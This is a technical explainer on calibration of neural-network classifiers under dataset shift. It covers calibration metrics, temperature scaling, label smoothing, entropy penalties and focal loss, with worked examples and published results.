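# Calibration-oriented training losses under dataset shift: focal loss, label smoothing and calibration-error penalties

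## Calibration, and what dataset shift does to it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling an X-ray healthy or diseased. Neural-network classifiers also attach a probability to each answer, and a classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the predictions a calibrated classifier makes with probability 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters when people act on these probabilities, as when a hospital sends low-confidence scans to a doctor and accepts the classifier's answer on the rest.

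Standard training often produces networks whose probabilities are too high. Calibration losses address this by changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They include label smoothing, entropy penalties, focal loss and penalties on an estimate of calibration error. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for years researchers judged such methods mostly on in-distribution data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. Once a classifier is in use, though, the data change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. This is called dataset shift.

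### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence, the largest of the probabilities, is 0.66. Doubling all three logits doesn't change the prediction but raises the confidence to 0.86. Much of what follows relies on the fact that the prediction depends only on the order of the logits, while the confidence also depends on their size.

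Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value $p$, predictions with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten predictions at 0.7, of which seven are right. The set is perfectly calibrated, although each prediction is either right or wrong and so no single outcome matches 0.7. Most of the literature considers only the probability of the top class, while stricter definitions require the probabilities of every class to be accurate.

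### Measuring calibration, and ranking

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier labels 100 images, and three bins of equal width hold its predictions.

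| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The ECE is 0.115. Most of it comes from the top bin, which is typical because trained networks make most of their predictions at high confidence. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish between them because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap. Published work commonly uses 15 bins.

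ECE has some well-known flaws. A classifier that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is about zero even though it is useless. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc calibration methods, which correct probabilities after training. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a classifier gives 0.9 to two equal groups of images and gets 100% of one right and 80% of the other, its average accuracy is 90% and the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

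*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes two opposite biases in the ECE estimate. Binning pushes the estimate down, and having few predictions in each bin pushes it up. The upward bias depends on the model's accuracy, and in one family of image networks, changing the number of bins was enough to reverse the relation between ECE and classification error. This makes ECE harder to compare under shift, where accuracy drops sharply from one test set to the next.

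For these reasons many papers report the Brier score beside ECE. For each input, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), then averages over inputs, so it needs no bins. A perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0. The classifier that assigns 0.1 to every class scores 0.90, so it gets a poor Brier score despite its good ECE. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

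The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the power to tell the classes apart, so a lower score may reflect an improvement in either. Berta and colleagues note that a correction on top of a frozen classifier cannot improve its discrimination, so any gain must come from calibration. A new training loss can change both at once, which makes its effect on calibration harder to judge from the Brier score alone.

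Unlike either of those measures, the AUROC isolates ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores above a randomly chosen member of another. Suppose two right predictions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right prediction has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because only the order counts, halving every confidence would make a calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged. Researchers use the AUROC both for error ranking, where the groups are right and wrong predictions, and for detecting foreign inputs.

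### Why cross-entropy makes networks overconfident

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network classifies an example correctly if the right class has the largest logit, but the loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce. Once the answers are right, the easy way to reduce the remaining loss is to enlarge the logits. In the example above, if the first class is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.42 to 0.15 without changing the answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) contains a short proof that when a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss.

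The network gets some test examples wrong, and on those the same doubling can raise the loss. If the second class had been the correct one, for example, the loss would have risen from 1.42 to 2.15.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, the average loss on test images began to rise. The increase came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Test ECE rose over the same period. Stopping training earlier can limit this, but it can also reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

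How far the logits grow depends on the training set-up. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between classes. The loss has no finite minimiser and the norm of the weights diverges, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result. Practical training usually limits this growth. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that after a network has memorised its training set, the logits are bounded by weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and by a small constant in the Adam optimiser. This fits the older observation by Guo and colleagues that more weight decay improves calibration, even past the point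 where it stops helping accuracy.

Logit growth is probably not the whole explanation for overconfidence. Lane cites theoretical work by Bai and colleagues in which plain logistic regression is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters, where memorisation is very unlikely to be the cause.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into wide use, can correct logits that are too large by dividing them all by a single number $T$ after training. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy don't change.

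Practitioners choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note the apparent paradox that the same loss both causes overconfidence and corrects it. The correction works because the held-out data include mistakes, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single misclassified example gives the loss a unique minimum. With no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, so fitting the temperature on a perfectly memorised training set would make overconfidence worse.

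Temperature scaling is a small change with a large effect. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10. More flexible corrections have since outperformed it. In the *CalArena* benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, the best method for multiclass problems was a carefully regularised one that also mixes logits across classes. Temperature scaling is still the default baseline, and any calibration loss must be judged against it.

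Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. $T$ is fitted to the network's overconfidence on the validation set. Scaling might bring mean confidence to 0.90 on clean images, where accuracy is also 0.90. On blurred images, accuracy might then fall to 0.60 while mean confidence falls only to 0.80. The clean data could not have revealed this gap of 0.20.

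### Three kinds of unfamiliar data

Corruption shift comes from degrading images artificially. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C consist of the ordinary test images with noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts added by software at five levels of severity. The labels stay valid and the level of corruption is known, so researchers can plot calibration against severity.

In natural shift, the data come from a different real source but the classes stay the same. Roschewitz and colleagues study several such shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and chest X-rays from different patient populations. They warn that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold for realistic shifts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on CIFAR-10-C.

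Under both corruption and natural shift, the correct label is still one of the training classes, so accuracy can be measured. Confidence should fall by as much as accuracy does. Uniformly low confidence would also be a failure, because the network should remain confident on images it still recognises reliably, such as a slightly foggy photograph.

An OOD (out-of-distribution) input belongs to none of the training classes, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a house number. Every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so there is no accuracy for confidence to match. Users instead need a score that separates these inputs from legitimate ones, and low confidence often serves as that signal. The literature does not always distinguish OOD inputs from corrupted images that still belong to a training class. Mukhoti and colleagues count CIFAR-10-C, which consists of such corrupted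 images, among their out-of-distribution sets. A detector that flagged every blurred cat would do well on that test but would not help a user who wanted the cat classified.

### The 2019 benchmark and its revisions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the question for this field, which is whether calibration on ordinary test data carries over to shifted data. For images, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them under 16 types of corruption, each at 5 intensities. They compared a plain network against temperature scaling, ensembles (the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks), dropout (averaging over random deletions of units) and several approximations to Bayesian inference, but did not include calibration losses.

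Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as corruption intensity rose. The quartiles of ECE across the corrupted test sets show how unevenly calibration worsened.

| Dataset | Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
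| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped at each quartile. But its upper quartile is worse than the plain network's median on both datasets, so good calibration on clean validation data gave no guarantee about the harder corruptions. Ensembles held up better, at the cost of training and running ten networks. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the team simulated shift by replacing some input features with random ones, and there temperature scaling did harm: median ECE went from 0.097 to 0.113. The Brier score worsened as well, from 0.385 to 0.391. (The paper's formula for that score divides by the number of classes, but many of the reported values are too large for that and must be undivided sums.)

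The methods ranked differently on OOD inputs than under corruption, so doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. On images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 networks with temperature scaling spread their probabilities more evenly than those using any other method, including ensembles.

These networks are old now, and later work has qualified the findings. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration still got worse under corruption, but much more slowly in newer designs such as the Vision Transformer. The architectures that were best calibrated on clean images also tended to remain so under shift. Minderer and colleagues varied the architecture, while Ovadia and colleagues held it roughly fixed and varied the method of estimating uncertainty, which may explain why the 2019 result seems to conflict with theirs. A choice between training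 losses looks more like the 2019 case.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent, heavily pretrained image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. The models' ECE fell as corruption grew more severe, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offsets the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so the offset is lost. On EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. After ConvNeXt and BEiT were fine-tuned on a dataset of skin lesions, they returned to the older pattern of ECE rising with error, which led Hekler and colleagues to attribute the ImageNet result to training rather than architecture.

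The same arithmetic applies to any calibration loss that lowers confidence everywhere. A model trained with such a loss can have a better ECE on corrupted images than one trained without it simply because it was underconfident on clean images, even if its confidence follows accuracy no more closely.

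## Label smoothing and entropy penalties

Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the correct class's logit grows, because its target gives that class a probability of exactly 1. Label smoothing lowers the target to a value that finite logits can match. An entropy penalty keeps the target at 1 and adds a loss term that increases as predictions become more confident. Researchers introduced both methods to improve accuracy and only later examined their effect on calibration.

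### A target within reach

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper on the design of image networks. It mixes the one-hot label with the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. With a smoothing strength of $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

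where $y_k$ is that class's entry in the one-hot label. This is equivalent to keeping the label with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise drawing a new one at random from all $K$ classes. The draw sometimes returns the original class, which is why the correct class ends up with slightly more than $1-\alpha$.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the network's probabilities, $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$, which is zero for every class only when the probabilities equal the target. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best prediction is therefore 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Under the softmax, the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the correct logit should exceed each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about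 4.5. With plain cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

Past that gap, the smoothed loss rises from 0.50 at a gap of 4.5 to 0.90 at a gap of 10, while plain cross-entropy falls from 0.094 to 0.0004. The best gap also depends on the number of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the same $\alpha$, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001, and the best gap is 9.1. In that setting, Szegedy and colleagues saw the error rate fall from 23.1% to 22.8%.

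Papers use two versions of the formula. The first spreads $\alpha$ over all $K$ classes, while Mukhoti and colleagues spread it over only the $K-1$ wrong classes. In their version, $\alpha = 0.1$ with ten classes gives targets of 0.90 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each wrong class. The difference between versions is negligible for ImageNet but matters when there are few classes. With two classes, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a correct-class target of 0.95 in the first version and 0.90 in the second. The first version is used below unless stated otherwise.

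### The pull towards uniform

Writing out the smoothed loss for an example with correct class $y$ separates it into two parts:

$$-\sum_k t_k \log p_k = (1-\alpha)\,(-\log p_y) \;+\; \alpha\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy with a reduced weight. The second is smallest when all classes have the same probability. Apart from a constant, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ to the prediction $p$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

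$$D(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_k a_k \log \frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

The divergence $D(u\,\|\,p)$ is zero when $u$ and $p$ are the same and positive otherwise. Label smoothing thus amounts to cross-entropy with a reduced weight plus $\alpha D(u\,\|\,p)$, which penalises predictions $p$ that differ from the uniform distribution $u$.

Label smoothing pulls predictions toward the uniform distribution with the same strength whether an input is easy or ambiguous. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show that if a class has a true probability of $\eta$ for some input, the best prediction under the smoothed loss is $(1-\alpha)\eta + \alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.55, and 0.99 becomes 0.90. Label smoothing is therefore not a proper scoring rule, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out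 in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. A network that made these predictions would be underconfident. Smoothing improves calibration to the extent that this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence the network would otherwise have had.

### The entropy penalty

The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the classes share it equally. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of it from the loss, so that training favours predictions with higher entropy:

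$$-\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

They also describe a version that acts only when the entropy falls below a threshold $\Gamma$, by adding $\beta \max(0, \Gamma - H(p))$ instead. The idea is to let the network learn quickly at first and to restrain it near the end of training, when overfitting sets in. (The paper prints this term, and the KL term for label smoothing, with a minus sign where a plus is needed.)

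The entropy penalty also pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution $u$, because $-H(p)$ equals $D(p\,\|\,u)$ minus a constant. The two methods differ in the direction of the KL divergence, and Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, treat them as the two ends of one family of penalties. Label smoothing uses $D(u\,\|\,p)$, which weights every class equally, so a single class with a probability near zero makes the penalty very large, and a probability of exactly zero makes it infinite. The entropy penalty uses $D(p\,\|\,u)$, which weights each class by its predicted probability, so classes with tiny probabilities hardly count and the penalty never exceeds $\ln K$. For ten classes, with the leftover probability shared equally among the wrong ones, the two penalties compare as follows.

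| Probability of the correct class | Smoothing's pull, $D(u\,\|\,p)$ | Entropy's pull, $D(p\,\|\,u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.9999 | 7.96 | 2.30 |

At 0.91 they are nearly equal. From 0.99 to 0.9999, smoothing's penalty more than doubles, while the entropy penalty has almost stopped growing.

The same coefficient value therefore limits confidence much less in an entropy penalty than in label smoothing. Setting the derivative of the entropy-penalised loss to zero gives $p_y\,g = 1/\beta$, where $g$ is the gap between the correct logit and the others. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 10 and a confidence of 0.9996, so the penalty barely limits confidence. To match the 0.91 that label smoothing gives at $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.24.

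As this would suggest, experiments with $\beta = 0.1$ have had mixed results. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, compared several calibration losses on in-distribution data. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic, ECE was 22.75% with cross-entropy, 22.97% with the entropy penalty and 8.07% with label smoothing at 0.05. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, though, the entropy penalty did almost as well as label smoothing. It reduced ECE from 5.85% to 3.01%, while label smoothing reduced it to 2.79%.

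The best strength for the entropy penalty seems to vary a lot between tasks. When Pereyra and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for accuracy and similar measures, the best value was 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on handwritten digits and 2.5 in machine translation, while the best smoothing strength was 0.1 in all three. Meister and colleagues, by contrast, searched more finely in machine translation and found smoothing harder to tune than the penalty. Translation quality was about the same once both methods were tuned.

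Since the two penalties act differently, researchers can combine them. Roschewitz and colleagues did so, citing their "symmetric effects", with a smoothing strength of 0.05 and an entropy penalty of 0.1. They chose the values that gave the best average in-distribution calibration across eight datasets, then kept them fixed.

Combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty lowers confidence more than their separate effects suggest. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.05 alone, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.955. An entropy penalty of 0.1 alone gives 0.9996, but adding it to the smoothing gives about 0.92. The entropy penalty has almost no slope when confidence is close to 1, and smoothing keeps the network's confidence below that range.

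### Calibration on in-distribution data

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) argued for label smoothing as a calibration method. They compared it with training without smoothing and with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation. For translation, they measured the calibration of each next-token prediction given the correct preceding tokens.

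| Task | Network | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 ($T = 1.9$) | 0.024 ($\alpha = 0.05$) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 ($T = 1.4$) | 0.035 ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
| Translation | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 ($T = 1.13$) | 0.019 ($\alpha = 0.1$) |

Label smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error on every task. Temperature scaling removed slightly more each time, although Müller and colleagues had not tuned the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ much on ImageNet.

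Label smoothing trains with a constant target of about 0.91, but it can still produce the range of confidences that calibrated predictions need. Müller and colleagues, who found this surprising, plotted the activations of the layer before the logits. They found that smoothing gathers the training examples of each class into a tight cluster, a pattern that also makes smoothed networks worse teachers for smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, the validation examples spread out from these clusters towards the centre of the plot, where the network is less sure of the class, and this gave the full range of confidences.

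The translation results show that better ECE does not necessarily mean better probabilities overall. Smoothing improved ECE and BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, but worsened cross-entropy on held-out text. The network trained on ordinary labels had lower cross-entropy at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. This would be expected, because the smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule.

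Later comparisons have been less favorable to label smoothing when every network gets temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on eleven combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images and text. Before temperature scaling, label smoothing at 0.05 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on ten of them, but after scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE on all eleven. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-121, for example, label smoothing had an ECE of 12.89% before scaling, against 20.98% for cross-entropy, and 7.52% after scaling, against 4.27%.

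In Horowitz and Gal's 2026 experiments, label smoothing had a higher test cross-entropy after temperature scaling than plain training in all five image settings, for instance 0.219 against 0.186 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It had a lower cross-entropy on some other data, including 20 Newsgroups (0.636 against 0.731). So on image data, much of the benefit of smoothing seems to come from lowering overall confidence, which a single temperature does more easily.

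### Too much smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the labelled class by the same amount for every training example, whether or not the network is overconfident on that kind of example. If the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ is too large for the dataset, the network becomes underconfident on clean data.

The temperatures that Mukhoti and colleagues fitted show that label smoothing can make networks underconfident. For networks trained with smoothing, the best temperature was below 1, and so raised confidence, for three of the four architectures on CIFAR-10 (0.8 or 0.9) and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (0.7). With a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised ECE from 3.23% to 4.26%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ECE barely changed, from 15.32% to 15.23%, but the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7 because smoothing had replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence.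 On CIFAR-100, the same smoothing strength was too weak to remove overconfidence in most architectures, and their best temperatures stayed above 1.

Liu and colleagues varied the strength directly, using a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | ECE (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 65.02 |
| 0.05 | 3.17 | 65.78 |
| 0.1 | 6.53 | 65.02 |
| 0.2 | 12.05 | 65.39 |
| 0.3 | 18.04 | 65.60 |

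Accuracy hardly changes with $\alpha$, so choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy alone would not reveal the rise in ECE. At 0.1, a common default, ECE is already worse than with no smoothing. The increase is presumably due to underconfidence, since stronger smoothing lowers confidence. These plain networks were also much better calibrated than those of Mukhoti and colleagues on the same dataset (ECE of 3.73% against 15.32%), so the right amount of smoothing depends on the training set-up as well as the data.

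Combining smoothing with the entropy penalty carries the same risk. When Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on their eight datasets, the combination gave the best uncorrected calibration under shift on six of them, but it worsened in-distribution calibration on three of those six.

### Adjusting the amount of smoothing

Several methods try to avoid this blanket effect. Margin-based label smoothing, the proposal of Liu and colleagues, starts from the distance between the largest logit and each of the others. They show that ordinary smoothing approximates a penalty proportional to these distances, which keeps pulling all the logits together however small the distances become. Their version applies the penalty only to the part of a distance that exceeds a margin $m$:

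$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big)$$

They fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and chose $m$ on validation data, which gave 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. With ten classes, a gap of 6 between the correct logit and all the others corresponds to a confidence of 0.978. Below that confidence, the network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with no pull towards uniform predictions. Above it, the penalty has a steeper slope than the cross-entropy and stops the gap from growing. Fully learned examples still share one confidence ceiling, the same one that ordinary smoothing would set with an $\alpha$ of about 0.024.

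Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, object that both ordinary and margin-based smoothing follow one fixed rule and address only overconfidence. FedLAS gives each training example $i$ its own smoothing strength, which it recalculates as training proceeds:

$$\alpha_i = 2\alpha \cdot \text{sigmoid}(s \cdot d_i \cdot n_i)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and twice the base strength $\alpha$. The quantity $n_i$ is a proxy for confidence, calculated as the sum of the absolute activations in the layer before the logits and expressed in standard deviations above or below a running average. Bahavan and colleagues prefer it to the softmax probability because softmax probabilities are close to 1 for most examples. A clear handwritten digit produces stronger activations, and so a higher $n_i$, than a poorly written one.

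A small additional network sets the direction $d_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$ from the example's logits, without validation data to show which examples are overconfident. When $d_i$ is $+1$, the method treats the example as overconfident and applies more smoothing as activations get stronger, whereas when $d_i$ is $-1$ it applies less. The sensitivity $s$ is fixed and chosen on validation data. With a base strength of 0.05 and $s = 4$, an example whose activations are half a standard deviation above average gets a smoothing strength of 0.088 if $d_i$ is $+1$ and 0.012 if it is $-1$. An example with average activations gets 0.05 either way. The same rule can also set the weight of the margin-based penalty.

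Neighborhood Smoothing, the method of Horowitz and Gal, smooths predictions across similar examples without changing the labels. After an initial period of ordinary training, it uses the network's internal representations to find the ten nearest neighbours of each training example. It then adds a penalty to the cross-entropy when an example and a neighbour receive different probabilities. The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that stays between 0 and 1. Horowitz and Gal use cross-entropy on validation data to choose when to introduce the penalty and its initial weight, which then shrinks gradually over the rest of training.

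How much smoothing an example receives therefore depends on how far its prediction differs from those of its neighbours. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time on each of two neighbouring kinds of image but gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.75. Moving both to the average of 0.85 reduces the total squared error from 0.025 to 0.005. If both confidences were 0.95, the penalty would not reduce their overconfidence. Horowitz and Gal prove a general condition that averaging helps only if the neighbours' calibration errors differ by more than their true chances of being right. Temperature scaling is still needed to correct overconfidence shared across the whole network.

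## Focal loss

Label smoothing lowers the training target. Focal loss keeps the target at 1 and instead changes how much each example counts. If a network gives the correct class a probability of $p$, its focal loss on that example is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

Focal loss multiplies ordinary cross-entropy by the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$. The factor shrinks as $p$ rises, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how sharply. At $\gamma = 0$ the factor is always 1, so focal loss equals cross-entropy.

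Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection. A detector examines many regions of each image, most of which contain only background. Each easy background region adds little to the loss, but together they can outweigh the few regions that contain objects. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) explain that focal loss corrects this imbalance by giving hard examples more weight than easy ones. An example at $p = 0.2$ has about 15 times the loss of one at $p = 0.9$ under cross-entropy, and nearly 8,000 times under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the same reweighting could prevent overconfidence.

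### How the gradient changes

The derivative of the focal loss with respect to $p$ is

$$-\frac{(1-p)^\gamma}{p} + \gamma(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

For cross-entropy it is $-1/p$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

Both losses depend on the network's weights only through $p$, so by the chain rule, an example's focal-loss gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $g$. When $g$ is above 1, the example's gradient is larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy.

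| Probability of the correct class | $g$ at $\gamma = 1$ | $g$ at $\gamma = 3$ | $g$ at $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |

For a confident example with $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 3$, the two terms of $g$ are 0.001 and 0.0028, so $g$ is about 0.004. The cross-entropy gradient on the correct logit has magnitude $1-p = 0.1$, and focal loss reduces it to 0.0004. A network trained with cross-entropy would have to reach a confidence of 0.9996 before its gradient became that small. For a hard example with $p = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 5$, the terms are 0.33 and 0.66, so $g$ is 0.99 and the gradient is about the same as under cross-entropy.

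This should slow the growth of the logits late in training, and Mukhoti and colleagues observed the expected pattern in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last layer's weights were at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250 they became smaller under focal loss, around the time that the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated.

They also trained a two-parameter linear classifier on synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped. Focal loss and cross-entropy gave the same decision boundary, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights and made almost all its mistakes with confidence above 0.9. This comparison is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks, because if the labels were flipped at random, a confidence of about 0.9 is correct far from the boundary and anything lower would be underconfident.

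A larger $\gamma$ makes the gradient shrink at a lower $p$. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that when $\gamma$ is 7 or above, the gradient nearly vanishes around $p = 0.5$, where the prediction is still ambiguous, and training fails. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) later found a milder effect when they trained ResNet-50s with $\gamma = 7$ in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100, but rose by a point on Tiny-ImageNet.

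### The link to entropy

A second explanation by Mukhoti and colleagues connects focal loss to the entropy penalty. For $\gamma \ge 1$, Bernoulli's inequality states that $(1-p)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\log p$, which is never negative, gives

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p \;\ge\; -\log p - \gamma\,(-p\log p)$$

The quantity $-p\log p$ is the correct class's share of the prediction's entropy $H$, so it cannot exceed $H$. Focal loss is therefore at least $-\log p - \gamma H$, the entropy-penalised loss with coefficient $\gamma$. Lowering focal loss lowers an upper bound on this loss, and so favours predictions that are both accurate and spread out.

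The bound is loose, however. Focal loss keeps falling until $p = 1$, as cross-entropy does, whereas with $\gamma = 3$ the right-hand side of the inequality is lowest at $p \approx 0.63$. That minimum therefore doesn't show where training settles. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss on one-hot labels has no optimal confidence below 1, and it limits confidence only by making it rise very slowly near 1.

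### Choosing $\gamma$ for each example

For any $\gamma$ there is a threshold probability at which $g = 1$. Focal loss produces larger gradients than cross-entropy below this threshold and smaller ones above it. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted a threshold of about 0.25, which requires a $\gamma$ of about 3. A threshold of 0.2 requires a $\gamma$ of about 5. Their schedule, FLSD-53 (for "sample-dependent focal loss"), uses $\gamma = 5$ when the predicted probability of an example's correct class is below 0.2, and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

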